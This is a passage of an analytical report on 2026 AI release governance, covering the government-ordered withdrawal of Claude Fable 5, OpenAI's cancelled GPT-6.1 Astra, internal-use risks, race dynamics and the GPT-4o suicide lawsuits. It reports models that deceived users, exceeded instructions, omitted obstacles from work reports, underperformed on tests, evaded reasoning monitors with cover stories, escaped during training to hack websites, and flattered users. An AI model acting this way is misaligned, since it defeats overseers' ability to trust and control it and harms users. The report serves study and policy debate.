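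Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and reviewed it with a few companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the public could not find out which models it covered or who the trusted partners were (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). In early September, several agencies were sued over the secrecy (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

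The limits on Fable did not last, and by December the public could use its successor, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had made its own decision to hold back its next model for six weeks to improve security (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

### The cost of switching a model off

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in under five hours, which nobody could have done with gpt-oss. But the withdrawal hurt people who had done nothing wrong. A British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using the model when it was withdrawn. Americans lost access too, although the order was not meant to stop them from using it. Customers had no warning and no part in the negotiations, and Spencer Fane's lawyers advised them to address sudden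 government shutdowns in future contracts. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and concluded that foreigners who control such infrastructure can also shut it off.

The withdrawal probably did only modest harm, because the model had been out for just three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The harm would have grown as customers came to depend on the model, so a regulator with doubts about a model has good reason to raise them before launch or very soon afterwards. Customers who know that a model could be shut down suddenly also have a reason to keep a second one ready, which makes later withdrawals less harmful.

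### How much proof should a regulator need?

A regulator that had to wait for proof of danger would always be too late, so it must be able to act on suspicion. How strong the suspicion should be depends on what is at stake. Suppose that keeping the model offline costs the public 1 unit a week, and leaving it online for a week costs 50 if the jailbreak is serious. Suspending the model is then worthwhile as long as the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds

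1 ÷ 50 = 2%

These numbers are invented, but they show why officials might reasonably have acted on 12 June. The officials had a new report from a technically competent company that held a stake in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

By the same calculation, they must keep checking the report. If weaker models can reproduce everything in it, the chance that it is serious may drop below 2%, and then each further week offline does more harm than good. Anthropic had made a first comparison with weaker models by the evening of 12 June, and government testers could have repeated it over the weekend, but the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

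Lutnick's order had no end date. An emergency suspension that expired after a week or two would have let officials act quickly on thin evidence, then required them to produce better evidence to extend it. Temporary restraining orders in American federal courts work similarly. A judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason.

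On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had judged them all by one standard, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access. A regulator ought to be able to answer all of these questions, in a classified briefing if necessary, and the members offered to attend one.

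One could object that requiring more evidence to recall a model than to delay one rewards companies for launching first and arguing later. Requiring developers to submit their most capable models for testing before launch would solve this by giving officials a fair chance to object first. Anthropic apparently submitted its model voluntarily, and the government's sudden reversal gave other companies less reason to do the same. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government. Outside researchers might also hesitate to report a small flaw if doing so could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

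### Power without published rules

An elected government has a better claim than a private company to decide which risks the public should take. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some security experts opposed any such licensing, arguing that it would slow American companies without restraining foreign criminals.

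Officials have a good reason to keep their hacking tests secret. If they published them, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and hostile states would learn what worries the NSA. This reason doesn't apply to the procedure, so officials could safely publish who makes the decision, how long a suspension lasts and how a company can challenge it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the executive order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the voluntary framework.

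Secrecy also favours large companies, because small developers cannot prepare for rules that only their biggest competitors have read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely absent when the government previewed the framework.

The worst effect is that nobody can rule out favouritism. Before the order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks had accused Anthropic of scaremongering to win favourable regulation. He denied that these quarrels had anything to do with the order, and he may have been right. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Published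 criteria would have let Ball and others compare Anthropic's treatment with OpenAI's. In June officials had the excuse that the rules did not exist yet, but they had written them by August.

### Does the government share the blame?

A building inspector who carelessly approves an unsafe balcony is partly to blame when it collapses, though the builder is no less to blame. The inspector is responsible because he could have found the fault and stopped the work, and because people relied on his approval. Government testers of AI models are moving closer to the inspector's position. Under a purely voluntary agreement, they owe the developer and the public careful tests and honest warnings, but can't be blamed for failing to stop a launch they had no power to stop. After 12 June, the government could hardly claim to lack that power.

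If officials did approve Fable 5 before its launch, they were partly correcting their own decision when they ordered its withdrawal. The testers weren't necessarily careless, since they had limited time and no amount of testing finds every narrow jailbreak. They would deserve blame if they had ignored a serious weakness or let the public believe their approval covered more than they had tested.

The government took on more responsibility with GPT-5.6 because it cleared individual customers. If one of those customers had used the model for an attack, the officials who approved that customer would have had to answer for their decision, and OpenAI would still have had to answer for the model and its safeguards. A developer remains responsible even after its model passes a government test, because it knows the model best, earns the money from it and decides when to propose a launch.

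Holding the testers to account would be difficult. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Someone harmed by a government-approved model would therefore struggle to find out what the testers had known. They also could not use the order to sue the testers because, under a clause common in executive orders, it gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court.

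## GPT-6.1 Astra and other withheld models, 2026: is holding back safer?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 on government orders, but OpenAI seems to have decided on its own. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the cancellation. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, especially at doing tasks without human help.

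That improvement was part of the problem. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. This version "didn't quite meet the bar", Jain said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had done poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

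The two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to update a report, and one of the files it needs is locked. An agent that exceeds its authority might open the file with a colleague's password. If it is also dishonest about its own actions, it might leave this out of its summary, and the user would have no reason to check.

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model. But OpenAI kept the base model and planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on it while working on the faults.

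### Should the company decide alone?

Outside experts welcomed the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Barez also warned that training a model to pass the tests that exposed a fault may not remove the fault.

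Jackson found it "incredibly worrying that OpenAI is the one making this call at all". The company had to scrap the model a day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. A company under such pressure may not choose caution every time. Jackson also distrusted OpenAI because of its record on disclosure. OpenAI's agents had accessed Australian government medical data, and the company apparently took weeks to tell officials.

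A regulator with the power to block releases would not have needed to use it in this case, because OpenAI withheld the model on its own. Jackson's argument applies to the next borderline model, which OpenAI might decide to release without any outsider seeing the test results. Baronchelli's comparison with cars supports Jackson's argument, because governments, not carmakers, decide how well brakes must work.

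If a regulator could veto a release, the company could still cancel it, so a release would need approval from both. This would reverse the unilateralist's curse. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve it only 4% of the time. The benefit would be smaller if the regulator relied on the company's own tests, and requiring two approvals would also hold up more harmless models.

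### GPT-6.2 Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better professional documents, programming and computer use at a lower cost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the safety results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and quotes OpenAI's finding that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Since GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than earlier models, OpenAI had probably fixed much of what was wrong with it.

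But the repair was incomplete. Both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles in reports on their work, which resembles the dishonesty that contributed to GPT-6.1 Astra being withheld. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz concluded that equal scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because test results become less reliable as models learn to recognise tests. That is plausible, but nobody can say how misleading the scores are.

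OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework. GPT-6 Astra had been the first model to get that rating, on 1 September, after OpenAI's August warning that it could not rule it out. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
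- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

In one test, GPT-6 Astra built a chain of exploits that let it run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a web page.

The rating does not itself forbid release, because it measures what the model could do without safeguards, and the release decision depends on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model rated High, the level below Critical, until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release.

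OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains how the company applied this rule to GPT-6 Astra. To keep criminals from using the model for attacks, OpenAI trained it to refuse more firmly, added classifiers, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. To keep the model from attacking something without permission, OpenAI improved its alignment and added monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

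In OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the defence still depends heavily on other layers, such as the classifiers, which might catch what the model does not refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra was at first easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, and OpenAI had to adjust which requests the model refused.

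The evidence on unauthorised actions was mixed. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting ways to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But on the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson describes how it invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had said were real. The two sets of tests covered different situations, so both results may be correct, but OpenAI's tests clearly did not capture all of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour.

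The framework doesn't specify how much evidence would show that the remaining risk is small enough, and leaves that judgement to OpenAI's leaders. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argued that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The events of 2026 partly support this criticism. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of a real standard, even though withholding it did the company some harm, but outsiders could not tell how high that standard was or whether GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet the same one.

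### Models too dangerous to release

On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

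Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common this view is among thousands of employees. But what they described is consistent with what OpenAI has published about GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the ones they were discussing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, and that it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

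Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The companies could then sell products built with a model, for example in science or business, without giving customers the model itself. The public would miss out on very capable models. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

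An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

### The danger inside the company

Withholding a model stops outsiders from misusing it, but the developer's own staff can keep using it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its models. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on AI rose from roughly $150 a day in July 2026 to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the jump began when staff got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they were using it in their daily work before OpenAI warned that it might be Critical.

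Internal use can be more dangerous than public use because a company gives its models more access internally. OpenAI had regarded internal use of its frontier models, and their largest training runs, as its riskiest work because these can combine strong abilities with access to sensitive systems and networks. But in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it had not monitored every training run or test in which models could use tools.

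The best-known accidents happened before release, so withholding the models from the public could not have prevented them. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped during testing and training and hacked into commercial and government websites.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These expensive precautions addressed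 internal dangers that exist whether or not a model is released.

Outsiders also find it harder to examine a model that only its developer can use. AISI discovered the simulated attacks by a released model that had done better than any earlier OpenAI model on the company's own alignment tests. A company that keeps a model to itself can choose who tests it and what they may publish. But this is a stronger argument for giving independent testers access than for releasing the model, since government testers already examine some unreleased models.

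Withholding a model protects much better against criminals than against a model that exceeds its authority or deceives people. A developer's few thousand employees include far fewer criminals than the general public does, but the model may still deceive those employees or exceed the authority they give it. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra protected customers, who would have given the model access to their files and accounts, but it could not make the model safe for OpenAI's own staff.

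### A waiting period before the next model

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 days, before a developer may use a new model internally to train its successor, according to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026). The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one and progress accelerates.

Suppose a new model could help its developer build the next one in 30 days. Without a limit, the developer could build about 12 generations in a year. With a 60-day wait, each generation would take 90 days, so it could build about four. People would have two months to study each model before it influenced the next.

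The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the idea but wants the 60 days to start only when the developer releases the model to the public. A company that tested a model privately for 60 days before release would then need 150 days for each generation. A company that never released a model could never use it to train a successor.

Patel expects the gap between public and internal models to grow if nothing prevents it. Each release may anger workers whose jobs it threatens and provoke the government, while internal research attracts less attention. Companies may also come to think they will earn more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. Patel cites a leaked letter in which an investment fund estimated that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than a tenth in the first half of 2026. The fund also estimated that more than 70%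 of Anthropic's computing goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. If this is roughly right, customers already get less than 30% of that computing.

Willison (2026) quotes a proposal by Jeremy Howard that would reverse the current arrangement. The company with the best model would not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could have access to it. Howard opposes slowing AI down and was challenging those who say they want to. He thought the rule would stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could still use the best model to build a better one. The rule would, however, stop the leader from using its own model to extend its lead, and it would do more than Amodei's proposal to prevent a concentration of power.

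### Is a model too risky for the public too risky for research?

Patel mainly argues that releasing a powerful model is dangerous, but using it to build a stronger one is more dangerous. If a developer can't be confident that users won't jailbreak the model and do harm, it certainly shouldn't let the model help build its successor.

This is right if the developer distrusts the model itself. A model that leaves obstacles out of its reports would give researchers a false picture of their experiments, including those meant to show that the next model is safe. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* describes the worry that misaligned models might scheme in ways that involve the training of other models. Its own concern is that AI systems doing research would focus on what they can measure and so make existing faults worse. Customers can stop using an unreliable model, but a fault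 passed to its successors might be much harder to find.

The claim doesn't hold if the developer mainly distrusts the users. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because criminals could have used it to attack software. An honest and obedient model might be very dangerous if criminals used it, yet safe for a few carefully supervised researchers to use. Failing to stop every jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a model would sabotage research.

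Patel could answer that the stakes in research are so much higher that even a small chance of sabotage matters more. Let p be the chance that a release leads to serious misuse, and M the harm that would do. Let q be the chance that the model corrupts its successor, and S the harm that would follow. Research use has the greater expected harm if

q × S > p × M

If p is 10% and q is 0.1%, S has to be more than 100 times M. Someone who thinks a corrupted successor could kill everyone may well accept that. But then the danger of research use comes from the size of S, and the model would be too risky for research even if its public release were perfectly safe, so fitness for public release would no longer be a useful test.

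Patel also seems to think that 60 days of public use without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use in research. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found the essay very convincing, doubted this with good reason. Customers use a model with safeguards, mostly for ordinary work, while researchers may use a version with fewer limits and more access. A model that waited for a chance to influence its successor would rarely find one in ordinary office work. Public use could still expose cruder faults, such as exceeding instructions, because millions of people would give the model tasks that its developer had never tried.

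Patel's rule would also give a company in a hurry to start the clock a reason to release a model before its safeguards were ready, or before defenders had repaired their software. Governments could avoid this by starting the clock when independent testers get full access to the version the researchers will use. That would keep much of the benefit of outside scrutiny, but the public would lose the guarantee of eventually getting the model, which matters to anyone who fears a growing gap between the companies and everyone else.

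### Losing the lead to a less careful rival

Many people in the industry reply that a careful developer who holds back will lose its lead to a careless one. This differs from the argument that someone else will release the same model anyway, because it also concerns who will build the later, more dangerous models. A leading company earns money to pay for safety research and has more influence over the rules. If it falls behind, that money and influence go to a less careful company.

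OpenAI has written a version of this argument into its framework. According to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company may change its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. Each company can defend such a clause as realistic, but if every company had one, the least careful could set the standard for all. Jackson names Google, SpaceXAI and Meta as companies with a strong incentive to catch up by ignoring safety concerns, though this is a prediction and not a report of what they did.

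The argument that a company risks losing its lead by withholding a model was more convincing when delaying a release also slowed research. A company that withholds a model but keeps using it internally may lose customers and revenue without slowing its research, and it can use the computing power it would have needed to serve customers for that research. Patel's figures suggest that this is increasingly realistic. The risk of losing the lead is now a better objection to pausing internal work than to delaying a launch. Even for internal pauses, the risk can be exaggerated, since OpenAI paused some of its most important training in August and still released its most capable model in September.

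The harm from a delay also depends on its length. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra left OpenAI without a new top model for seven weeks. That seems a small sacrifice to avoid releasing a model that deceives its users, and a reckless company would need a much longer delay to take the lead. A developer that had to hold back for a year because it could not solve the control problems Mills describes would have much better reason to worry about its rivals.

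### Slowing down together

If every developer slowed down, none would have to fall behind its competitors. In September, Altman and Amodei joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Altman also praised a proposal for industry-wide limits by OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic's head of alignment wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

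Whether such statements are enough depends on what the companies want. In a simple example, two companies can each slow down or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first company, in invented units, and the second company's position is the same.

| First company's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. A promise to slow down won't change this, but a penalty of more than 1 for racing would.

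Now suppose that the companies fear a catastrophe enough that racing against a slower rival is worth only 2. Each company then does best by doing whatever its rival does. If the first company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so it should slow down if p is above one half. Here the companies mainly need good reasons to trust each other.

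The leaders' competition for customers suggests the first situation, but their public warnings suggest the second. Denis Newman-Griffis, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, doubted that companies would slow down by themselves. "The more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see," Newman-Griffis told the Science Media Centre, calling for enforceable, government-led rules. Barez saw real momentum for an agreement between developers but worried about how they would use a pause and that companies would shape the rules for their own benefit.

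An agreement among American companies would also leave out their Chinese competitors. Since the best open-weight models were still some months behind in July, American companies could probably delay releases together for a short time without losing their lead. For a longer delay, they would need China's cooperation or have to accept that Chinese developers might catch up.

Compliance is harder to check for some limits than for others. Patel's version of the waiting period has the advantage that anyone can see when a company releases a model. Outsiders can't see whether the company is already using that model to build the next one, so inspectors would need access to its computing records, including logs like those from OpenAI's new monitors.

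## GPT-4o: who answers when a release harms users

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it, but OpenAI released GPT-4o to the public on 13 May 2024. Several families say GPT-4o contributed to the death of a relative, and they want the courts to make OpenAI pay damages. A verdict against the company would not settle which of the many people behind the release deserve blame.

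Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September and later confided in it about his distress. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that GPT-4o encouraged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family and helped him plan his death.

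### The claim of a rushed launch

The Raines say that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May. They allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to look for dangers. They cite unnamed "reports" for the one-week figure. They also quote an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

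OpenAI said in 2024 that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Later suits, including Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeat the Raines' claim but add little evidence about the launch because they use some of the same quotations.

Even if the claim is true, it may not explain Adam Raine's death. The team that said its work had been "squeezed" tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. More time for those tests would have shown little about how the model responds to a distressed teenager. The Raines have a better argument about the kind of test OpenAI used. They cite the GPT-5 safety report, in which GPT-4o correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. More time spent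 on single-question tests would not have revealed that weakness.

OpenAI also had eleven months between the launch and the death to find and correct a mistake made in a hurry, and it kept changing the model in that time. It had rewritten its rules for the model's behaviour five days before the launch, and it did so again in February 2025. The new rules told the model to support people in distress and point them to help, and not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines say that OpenAI gave up a strict refusal rule to keep users engaged. However, the old rule they quote covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, not all discussion of it. OpenAI may also have changed the rule because a flat refusal can leave someone in a crisis alone.

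### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in court on 25 November 2025, stating that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). The company added in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selectively from his chats.

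The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

The model may have referred him to help many times and also given him dangerous answers, so counting the referrals reveals little about its worst answers. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It wrote that the model might first mention a suicide hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

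### What courts have decided

In the rulings reported by early December 2026, courts addressed only procedure and early defences, not whether OpenAI was to blame for a death.

The ruling most useful to the families came in a suit against another company, Character.AI, over the suicide of a teenager who used its chatbot. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, had not shown at that early stage that free-speech protections barred the suit. Conway also treated the chatbot as a product because the complaint was about particular design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Other courts do not have to follow this ruling.

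In April 2026 another federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a suit over a murder-suicide continue alongside similar cases in California's courts (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He was ruling on which court should hear the case.

In February, California's courts combined 12 suits against OpenAI into one proceeding. By December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service.

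State governments have sued too. Eight state attorneys general filed suits on 14 October, after Florida sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. This may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because it depends less on what caused a particular death.

### The flattering update of April 2025

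Two weeks after Adam Raine died, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their own good. It flattered them, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The update could not have contributed to Raine's death, but *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains unusually openly how the company decided to release it.

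OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new scores had weakened the influence of its main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It released the model because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the testers' concerns,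 and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates and their known faults.

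The episode supports the case for hosted access and, to a lesser extent, for iterative deployment. Public use revealed within days what the tests had missed, and OpenAI could undo the release. But users notice crude flattery easily, whereas they may not complain about a model that gradually becomes their only confidant, so a developer cannot rely on them to report the more serious fault. The same month, Altman defended learning from public use "while the stakes are relatively low", which was true compared with human extinction but not for every user.

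### The problem of many hands

In its account, OpenAI wrote "we decided to launch the model" without naming anyone, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the same difficulty in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He called it the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to a government's decisions.

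Thompson preferred to judge each person by their own part in what happened. He rejected holding whoever is at the top responsible for everything, which can blame leaders for things they could not control and excuse everyone below them. He also rejected blaming the whole group, which leaves nobody in particular to answer for the harm.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues studied the same problem in engineering, in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). They were concerned with cases where it seems reasonable to hold a group responsible for a harm, although no single member meets the conditions for blame. Philosophers word these conditions differently, but four matter most for a release:

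- **Causal contribution:** something the person did, or failed to do, helped to bring about the harm.
- **Foresight:** the person knew that this kind of harm was likely, or should have known.
- **Control:** the person could have acted differently without an unreasonable sacrifice.
- **A duty attached to a role:** the person failed to do something that their position required.

### Five people and one release

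Suppose a researcher who helped build GPT-4o warned a manager that a week of testing was too short, but could not delay the launch. By reporting the doubt, the researcher did their duty and so bears little blame. Some people would say the researcher should also have resigned. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned days after the launch, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But if everyone who lost such an argument had to resign, the company would soon have nobody willing to object.

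The head of safety may also be unable to stop a launch, but has fewer excuses because they can refuse to describe the tests as sufficient. If the safety lead knew that testing with single questions reveals little about how a model behaves in long conversations, and approved the model without mentioning this, they failed at a central part of the job. Altman's willingness to go ahead anyway would not excuse them. Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, since it would clear anyone who could be replaced.

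If the Raines' account of the launch is accurate, Altman meets all four conditions: he chose the date, heard the warnings, could have waited, and, as chief executive, was responsible for the company's decisions. The problem of many hands would then not apply to him, however many people worked on the model. If staff had instead told him that the tests were complete, his foresight would be in doubt. It is also easier to show that he took a risk without examining it than that he foresaw this particular harm. Taking an unexamined risk is enough to call a launch reckless, but blame for a death requires a closer connection between the decision and the death.

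The Raines also sue up to ten investors, not yet named. They allege that these investors pressed OpenAI to release the model sooner, knowing this would cut the testing short. An investor who did that would share the blame, even though investors have no special duty to check a model's safety. Someone who only owned shares would have contributed money but lacked foresight and control. The law mostly reflects this difference, because shareholders do not normally have to pay for a company's wrongs.

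A user who tricks a model into helping with a crime easily meets the conditions for responsibility, since he intends the harm, controls what happens and has the ordinary duty not to hurt people. A teenager in a mental health crisis, by contrast, is less able to foresee and control what he does, and the safeguards exist to protect people like him. It would be wrong to treat both cases as "misuse" that shifts blame away from the developer.

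The April 2025 update is a better example of the problem of many hands than the launch the Raines describe. The people who ran the standard tests reported the results correctly, the expert testers mentioned their unease, and the decision-makers had favourable evidence from users. Each could say that they had done their job, because no one had been assigned to measure sycophancy. Assigning that duty in advance would close the gap. OpenAI's promise to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch will do so if a named person is responsible for the approval and can refuse it.

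### "The user did it"

When a user causes harm with a model, the user's choice excuses the developer only if the developer could not reasonably have expected it or guarded against it. Developers often argue that the user, and not the model, did the harm, but blame is not a fixed amount to be divided between the user and the developer. Someone who leaves a loaded gun in a school is no less careless because a pupil chose to fire it.

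Terms of use protect a company only weakly, because forbidding a use shows that the company foresaw it. In California, strict product liability covers uses that the maker could reasonably foresee as well as those it intended. A better defence would be that the user defeated a strong safeguard through unusual effort. Whether ChatGPT's safeguards were strong, and whether getting past them took unusual effort, are questions of fact that a court would need the full chats to answer.

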